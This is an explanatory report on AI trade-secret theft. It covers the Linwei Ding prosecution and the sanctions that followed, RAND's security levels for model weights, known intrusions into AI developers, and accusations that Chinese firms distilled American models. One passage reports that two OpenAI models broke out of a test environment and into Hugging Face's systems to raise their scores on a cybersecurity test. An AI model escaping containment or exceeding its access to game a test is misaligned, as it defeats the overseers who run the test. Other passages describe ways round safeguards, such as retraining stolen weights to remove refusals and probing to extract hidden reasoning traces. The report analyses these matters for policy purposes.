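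The prosecution's best answer is probably that Ding's offence did not end with the uploads. Section 1831 covers stealing a secret, downloading one without authorization, and possessing one knowing it was stolen, and the indictment also charged Ding under the downloading and possession provisions. In November 2023 he still had the files and was offering state-linked customers a copy of Google's platform, so his possession and his intention overlapped. This argument does not require guessing what he was thinking in 2022. It would still have to overcome Chhabria's complaint that prosecutors did not put a December theft to the jury, because a court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory the jury never considered.

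Prosecutors might have avoided the problem if Ding had taken new trade secrets that autumn. He uploaded more Google files on 2 December 2023, but according to the indictment, all seven categories of trade secrets were in the account he had filled earlier.

### The sentence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Business Today (2026) reports the same prison term but a $25,000 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

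The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. It argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that Ding intended to cause one, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). His lawyers also cited the judge's finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his company going. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, but the loss from a stolen design that nobody used is hard to measure, since Google still had its documents and no competitor had appeared with a copy.

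Ding was appealing his conviction as of October. The Next Web noted that prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal because it came after a jury had found him guilty. If they win, a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial.

### Sanctions after the acquittal

On 19 October, less than two months after the acquittal, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which provides for sanctions over significant trade secret theft. VOA Chinese (2026) named the five as Zhisuan; the company that manages MiraclePlus; two of its investment funds; and a partnership that the first fund owns.

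In *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, froze the funds' property under US jurisdiction and prohibited nearly all transactions with them, apart from imports of goods. It also barred significant American investment in them and cut them off from bank transfers and currency exchange under US jurisdiction. A separate licence allowed time to wind down existing business with some of the blocked entities. MiraclePlus invests in every start-up it admits to its programme, so the measures affect a much larger business than Ding's company, which had two full-time employees and one part-timer.

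The acquittal was no legal obstacle, because PAIPA does not require a thief to have acted for a foreign government. It covers foreign parties that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, or gave it significant support. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. The executive branch decides whether a case meets these conditions, and it does not need a trial or proof beyond reasonable doubt before acting. A target can ask to be removed from the list or challenge the decision in court.

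The case against Zhisuan is fairly easy to make, since a jury found that its founder, Ding, had stolen trade secrets and the judge found that he had done so partly for the company's sake. The case against MiraclePlus is less obvious. It received a stake in a start-up whose founder openly advertised a copy of Google's platform, which should have raised questions. But prosecutors told the jury that Ding had tricked MiraclePlus with a false reference and a misleading video, and he never turned the documents into a product that an investor could profit from. The published accounts of the trial do not show that MiraclePlus knew he had taken Google's files. It may have known, and the government may have evidence that it has not released, but PAIPA did not require the government to show that evidence to a court before acting.

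The public explanation also blurred the difference between the two standards. VOA Chinese's report on the sanctions cites the jury's January verdict that Ding had spied for China but does not mention that the judge had since overturned it. A reader could easily conclude that the sanctions were based on the espionage conviction, although only the theft convictions remained by October.

### Does a foreign link change the penalty?

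Anthony Levandowski also took secrets from Google, about self-driving cars, before joining Uber, another American company. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. In the *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020), prosecutors had recommended 27 months, citing the "egregiousness" of his conduct and the need to deter others. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

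Levandowski therefore received a longer sentence for a theft between American companies than Ding did for a theft meant to benefit a Chinese start-up. The comparison is rough, because Levandowski was a senior figure in a valuable project and the courts valued the losses differently. He had also pleaded guilty, which normally shortens a sentence.

In a similar case, an engineer named Kim took trade secrets from the American chipmaker Broadcom to a new employer that was developing competing products abroad. The US Department of Justice charged him with eighteen counts of theft but none of economic espionage. He pleaded guilty to three and was sentenced to eight months in prison. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that, in a more recent case over semiconductor designs, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to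 conspiracy and was sentenced only to time already served.

In these American cases, defendants did not receive heavier sentences for being foreign or having a foreign employer. A proven connection to a foreign state would raise the maximum sentence, but prosecutors may fail to win a conviction even when the defendant is state-owned. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise it had pursued for fifteen years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

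Taiwan's law gives more weight to where the stolen technology will be used. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. They sought 14 years in prison for one of the three, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron. They brought the case partly under the National Security Act, which makes it a separate offence to steal key national technology for use abroad. In the United States, a similar theft from an American chipmaker would probably have led to ordinary theft charges, because Japan is a friendly country and Tokyo Electron is a private company that supplies TSMC.

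## Theft of model weights by hacking

The approximately 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding copied from Google would not have let him run any of its models, but an intruder who copied a model's weights could have that model running within days, given suitable chips. The American research institute RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training.

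### What a stolen model is worth

Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Training costs are harder to find than file sizes. RAND quotes estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and the leading models of 2026 probably cost more. If a closed American model were the same size as Kimi K3 and cost $200 million to train, each gigabyte would represent about $71,000 of training.

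Running the model costs far less. Moonshot charges $10,000 for a billion tokens of output from K3.1 Pro, enough text for several thousand novels. The thief also needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Leading AI chips typically have 200 to 300 gigabytes each, so a single copy of a 2.8-terabyte model needs ten to fifteen of them. An intelligence agency could get that many despite US export controls, but a company serving millions of customers would need many thousands.

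The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because many of them are not in the weights. Anthropic screens requests to its models with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with broader classifiers and offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its hacking ability. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have had Mythos 5. The stolen model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but a thief can remove that behavior with further training, and can also train the model for new tasks. The developer could not see how the thief used the model or cut off access.

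RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how that a thief does not get by stealing weights. This know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief with only the weights would have a model that fell further behind with each new release.

This limit may not last. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the most valuable use of frontier models to shift from serving customers to in-house AI research. A stolen model that could do such research would supply some of the know-how its weights do not contain, although the thief would still need a lot of computing power for the experiments. thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* similarly says that the theft of Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system, would be "extremely bad".

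### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies, and defined five levels of protection. At each level, a developer should be able to stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; crude attacks on anyone who happens to be vulnerable |
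| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial espionage organizations |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state ranks highest |

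The levels depend on an attacker's resources rather than its nationality or motive. Defending against a private company acting alone, whether Chinese or American, would normally require SL3. Defending against China's intelligence services would require SL4, or SL5 if the leadership made a particular model a top priority. RAND estimated that the leading states can each carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but SL5-type operations only rarely.

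In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures listed for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and a developer could carry out every SL4 measure and still lose its weights to the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

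Later work has tried to make the top level, SL5, achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published a first draft of its standard a year later. The group wants AI companies to reach a point by 2028 or 2029 where they could switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They concentrate on what companies must start early, such as secure buildings and new chip features, and would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections. They leave open whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND work, proposes a national programme to reach the same goal.

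### Where the developers stand

Companies do not publish an official RAND security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate of companies' levels, and mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the non-profit evaluator METR compared developers' policies and found that all the developers promise to protect weights against increasingly sophisticated attackers as models become more dangerous, but these promises are little evidence of how well weights are protected now.

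In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter standard called ASL-3 for its most capable models and said that the standard's security measures were meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. According to its February 2026 risk report, the standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten private groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines those insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

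That definition covers many employees. An engineer in Ding's position, working on the systems that run a company's models, could well fall outside the protection Anthropic aims for. Anthropic's target includes criminal groups and corporate spies, but it seems somewhat below RAND's SL3 on insiders, which SL3 covers. Little had changed by August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reported that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop the most capable state attackers.

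Critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that the corporate espionage teams Anthropic has committed to defend against must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also sell Claude through their clouds, so Anthropic relies on potential rivals for part of its security. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic has withheld some details of its controls to avoid helping attackers.

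Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, but says the company cannot commit to that goal alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research organization, explains that a company that adopted this security while others did not might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would make the world less safe. This is a fair account of the competitive pressure, but it also means that the leading developers could each wait for the others while states remain able to steal model weights from all of them.

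AI may also make the security levels less reliable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models up to August 2026, found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If a criminal group can now do what once took a state agency, a system built to SL3 no longer stops every attacker that level was meant to stop.

### Known intrusions into AI developers

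In 2023, a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Model weights have leaked in ways other than hacking. RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people the developers had given access to, and neither is known to have involved a state operation.

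In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors took no weights and did not breach the company's core networks. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found out only because an outsider told it. The company then closed the route within a day.

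In an unusual case in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They were looking for information to improve their scores on a cybersecurity test, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). An investigator reasoning from motive alone would probably have suspected a competitor or a foreign state. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to help investigate. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the breach led to calls for new rules on testing.

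### Chinese hacking in related industries

Public accusations against Chinese state hackers are much more extensive in other industries. In January 2010 Google announced that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. RAND lists that campaign, Operation Aurora, among those that compromised the trade secrets of leading US companies. In 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American nuclear, metals and solar companies. The two governments promised in 2015 not to hack for commercial gain. In 2018 the department charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing jet-engine designs between 2010 and 2015.

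The case closest to AI is the hacking of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. In November 2023 the newspaper NRC reported that a hacking group linked to China had access to the company's network from late 2017 until early 2020 and took chip designs. NXP said the theft caused no material damage, partly because the designs were too complex to copy easily.

Beijing has consistently denied hacking companies for commercial gain. It called the 2014 charges fabricated and described China as a victim of American hacking. It had some grounds for the second claim, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown earlier that year that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. None of the accused officers has stood trial over the 2014 charges, so no court has tested the evidence. Still, the number and detail of the accusations make it hard to believe that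 Chinese state hackers have not targeted foreign companies' technology.

### Has a state stolen frontier weights?

As of December 2026, no government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. American officials have come close to alleging such a theft, but only in general terms. In Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance said, without identifying a model, victim or thief, that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes. Anthropic later quoted the remark in a statement on open-weight models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies issued a joint warning in September 2026 accusing Chinese AI companies of distillation.

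Model weights may already have been stolen without the public knowing. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years. The public learned the details of the NXP case almost six years after the hackers got in, and most of today's frontier models are less than a year old. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks even harder to detect. A victim that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep it from customers and investors.

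The lack of public reports is still some evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights, and it is stronger evidence if a theft would probably have come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has occurred. If a theft had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 44 per cent. If the chance were 80 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

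The lower probability of exposure applies to a state that keeps a stolen model for its own analysts or hackers, since nobody outside would see it, and the higher one to a company that builds a product on stolen weights. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American company could compare them with its own, and ordinary further training usually changes weights too little to hide a model's origin. No such match has been found, which is fairly good evidence that the best-known Chinese open-weight models are not stolen American ones, but very weak evidence about what an intelligence service may have on its servers.

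The opposite view is that developers and governments must assume theft has already happened. Its supporters cite a strong motive, capable attackers and a developer's own admission that no one in the industry can reliably keep them out. None of this shows that a theft has occurred. A state can run only a few operations at the highest level of effort, and it must choose between AI companies and military and diplomatic targets. Chinese companies' behaviour also counts against the idea that they have the weights. If Anthropic's accusations are true, Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to buy Claude's answers through false accounts, which would make little sense if they could already run Claude themselves.

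It is sensible for a company to assume theft has occurred when deciding how to protect its next model, because wrongly assuming otherwise could do so much harm. That assumption is a poor basis for accusing China or imposing sanctions, since it would justify the same response whether or not anything had been taken. To do either, a government needs attribution, which means publicly identifying the thief with supporting evidence.

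The risk is also likely to grow. Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, warns that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation will make stealing weights more attractive by closing off easier ways to get at a model. If so, the lack of a confirmed theft up to 2026 is a weak guide to what will happen once those measures work.

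## Distillation: how it works and what Chinese companies are accused of

A developer that cannot get a rival's model weights can still distill the model through its API. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US security agencies have accused named Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale without permission. Distillation is a common technique. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner, and academics regularly distill commercial models for research. CNAS says OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation.

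### The 2015 method

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, all at Google, described distillation as a way to transfer what a large model (the teacher) had learned to a smaller one (the student) that would be cheaper to run. They worked with models that classify inputs, such as pictures of handwritten digits.

A model of this kind gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score for class i, its probability is

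p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the teacher receives a photograph of a dog and gives "dog" a score of 6, "wolf" 3 and "car" 0. The probabilities are then about 95 per cent, 4.7 per cent and 0.2 per cent. An ordinary training label would contain only the word "dog", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this dog looks far more like a wolf than a car. At a temperature of 3 they become 67, 24 and 9 per cent, which makes the smaller ones easier to learn from.

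The student calculates its own probabilities, q_i, for the same photograph at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues usually added a second term for getting the correct label. On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. When the small network also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected its bias against the missing digit, the student still recognized 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

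### Training on generated text

A language model makes a similar choice for every token it writes, with each token in its vocabulary as a possible class. A competitor that could see all those probabilities could apply the 2015 method directly. Commercial APIs usually return only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. So the competitor trains its student to predict the teacher's text, just as it would train on text written by people. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y_1 to y_n, the loss is

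L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so one answer reveals much less than the full set of probabilities would. But averaged over many draws, this loss equals the 2015 loss at a temperature of 1. This is one reason volume matters, since a large number of answers partly makes up for the probabilities that the seller withholds.

In practice, a developer prepares prompts in an area where its model is weak, sends them to a stronger model, discards the faulty answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Toner describes this as a way of making synthetic training data, and it is now one of the main uses of distillation.

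### Four uses of a stronger model

CNAS distinguishes four uses of the stronger model, the simplest of which is writing training examples. The stronger model can supply answers for the student model to imitate, or generate new problems for the student to practise on during reinforcement learning.

Reasoning traces are often more useful for distillation than final answers. A trace is the step-by-step text a model produces before answering, so a student model trained on traces can learn the method as well as the result. American developers therefore hide or summarize their models' traces, and competitors must get around that protection to collect them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which approaches would work. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

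A stronger model can also clean a training set by removing duplicates, mistakes and poor writing. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in which Zhipu had Claude clean reasoning text the company had already collected.

The fourth use is grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether the student has translated a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking any features.

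A student model can learn from the scores Claude gives its work without being trained on any text Claude wrote. A search of the finished model for traces of Claude's style could therefore find nothing, even if Claude had shaped much of its training.

### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI had complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025, and on 12 February 2026 it set out its case in a memo to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CNAS reports that OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as the company added protections. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed early that year.

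Google published a threat report the same month. According to Lawfare, Google had found a campaign that sent Gemini about 100,000 queries, and CNAS says the aim was to extract the model's reasoning. The report is good evidence that someone was distilling Gemini, but it does not identify who. Toner nevertheless later told the Senate that Chinese firms had carried out the attacks that all three American companies detected. CNAS notes that Google named nobody, but elsewhere in the same paper it includes Google among the developers that attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities.

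Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February, when it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

All three companies targeted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria and write replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

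CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek is thought to have used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1, its best-known reasoning model. Even a third of the estimated total would be 8 to 21 times larger than that, though CNAS describes the difference as orders of magnitude. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. A research group could generate that many exchanges just by running a large set of tests several times, so the February figures are much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek.

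### Alibaba and Kimi K3

The White House memorandum of 23 April repeated the complaint in general terms and described tens of thousands of proxy accounts. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander".

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate banking committee about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That was more exchanges than it had attributed in February to the other three companies combined.

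Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded when the article appeared. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of distillation.

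In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in fifteen days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

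Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, since nobody pre-trains a model of that size in two weeks. But Moonshot could still have fine-tuned a nearly finished model on Fable's answers, because fine-tuning comes at the end of training and can take only days. Moonshot would also have had more time if 1 July was the date Fable returned to sale rather than its first release. Kratsios made a specific accusation without publishing the evidence for it, as researchers complained in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

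### The market for resold access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for what it calls national security reasons. Resellers known as transfer stations meet the resulting demand by obtaining access to American models and passing on their customers' requests for a fee.

Most of this trade may have nothing to do with distillation. CNAS found that the resellers serve a broad range of Chinese developers, researchers and others who want models they cannot buy directly, for work such as coding, translation and drafting. The leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales. Customers who use Claude for this kind of work are getting around Anthropic's restrictions on where it sells Claude, but they are not using it to train a competing model.

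Anthropic accuses the resellers of opening accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and of using access keys stolen from legitimate customers. It also found that some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations. SenseTime allegedly bought such transcripts for training. MiniMax allegedly set up its own resale service through a shell company that did not disclose its connection to MiniMax. The service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect conversations.

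The resale market makes it harder to tell who is behind a campaign. A single reseller can serve an AI lab, a student and a software company through the same accounts. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A large share of the "fraudulent accounts" Anthropic counted may therefore have belonged to resellers rather than the labs. It later found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Legitimate routing services, which offer many companies' models through one connection, can also hide the end customer from the developer, though the problem is milder.

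### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI models.

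The agencies went into most detail on DeepSeek and Moonshot, listing the American models that each had allegedly used. They accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, and StepFun of using Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding ability. By mid-2026, Z.ai had allegedly distilled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, collecting billions of tokens, as CyberInsider also reported. The agencies also listed MiniMax's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. This use may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it is not distillation.

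In the DeepSeek entry, the agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of those models did not exist when R1 and V3 first came out.

| Date | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
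| March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1-0528 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5–7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. They probably refer to GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The original V3 and R1 could therefore have drawn on at most three of the twelve models.

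Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for R1-0528, Grok 4 for V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the December version of V3.2. The agencies seem to have used one name for a whole family of MiniMax models too. They list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the sources for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October. Its successor, M2.1, came out in December.

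DeepSeek released no version of R1 after May 2025, so R1 cannot have learned from Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last three also came out in August and September 2025, after the campaign's reported end in "mid-2025". The simplest explanation for these discrepancies is that the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote and that the agencies combined its targets into one list. In that case, the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1 and V3, the models that made it famous.

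That also weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, which said that it covered only the final training run and not earlier research. Any distilled data missing from the figure must have come from models available by then, and no more than three of the models on the list were.

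Moonshot's list has different problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. This licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially, and does not prohibit training other models on its output. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account. If it did, OpenAI had allowed that use and it was not malicious.

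The list also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025. It lists "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" separately, though the first is a nickname for the second. The agencies may have copied names from logs or dataset labels without checking them. These errors are a reason not to rely on any single entry, but they do not show that the main accusation is false.

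The agencies also repeated the most prominent accusation of the summer, that Moonshot used "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic was in the best position to confirm this but did not do so publicly, even in the report it published two days later. That report described an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable's hacking skills, which Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards. It broke down Moonshot's traffic by model only for one ten-day batch of requests, most of which went to Claude Opus. Anthropic may have held something back, or the agencies may have had another source.

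### Anthropic's September report

In its report of 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five of them.

| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | In the US advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Yes |
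| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | No |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The September figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. But they put DeepSeek's daily average in July at more than five times its entire total in the February account. Some of the exchanges were for cleaning data or other jobs, so the counts do not measure how many training examples each company obtained.

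Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with requests from selected users of outside coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude without showing them the results.

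If these accusations are true, the campaigns also sent sensitive Chinese information to an American company. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic judged likely linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records of a single person from cameras in Chengdu. Some of the cameras were outside military facilities. A DeepSeek customer exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic could describe these cases because the requests had reached its systems.

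### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic has published the number of exchanges, the types of task and an approximate example of a suspicious prompt. It has also outlined how it identified the companies. It compared network addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans.

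Outsiders have to take the links on trust because Anthropic has not published the account records. Anthropic competes with these companies and also has a policy interest in the accusations, since it supports US controls on chip exports and argued in February that distillation strengthened the case for them. The three US agencies disclosed even less about their sources. They may have relied partly on data from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case their advisory is not fully independent confirmation. But they named StepFun, which Anthropic did not, so they probably had some information of their own.

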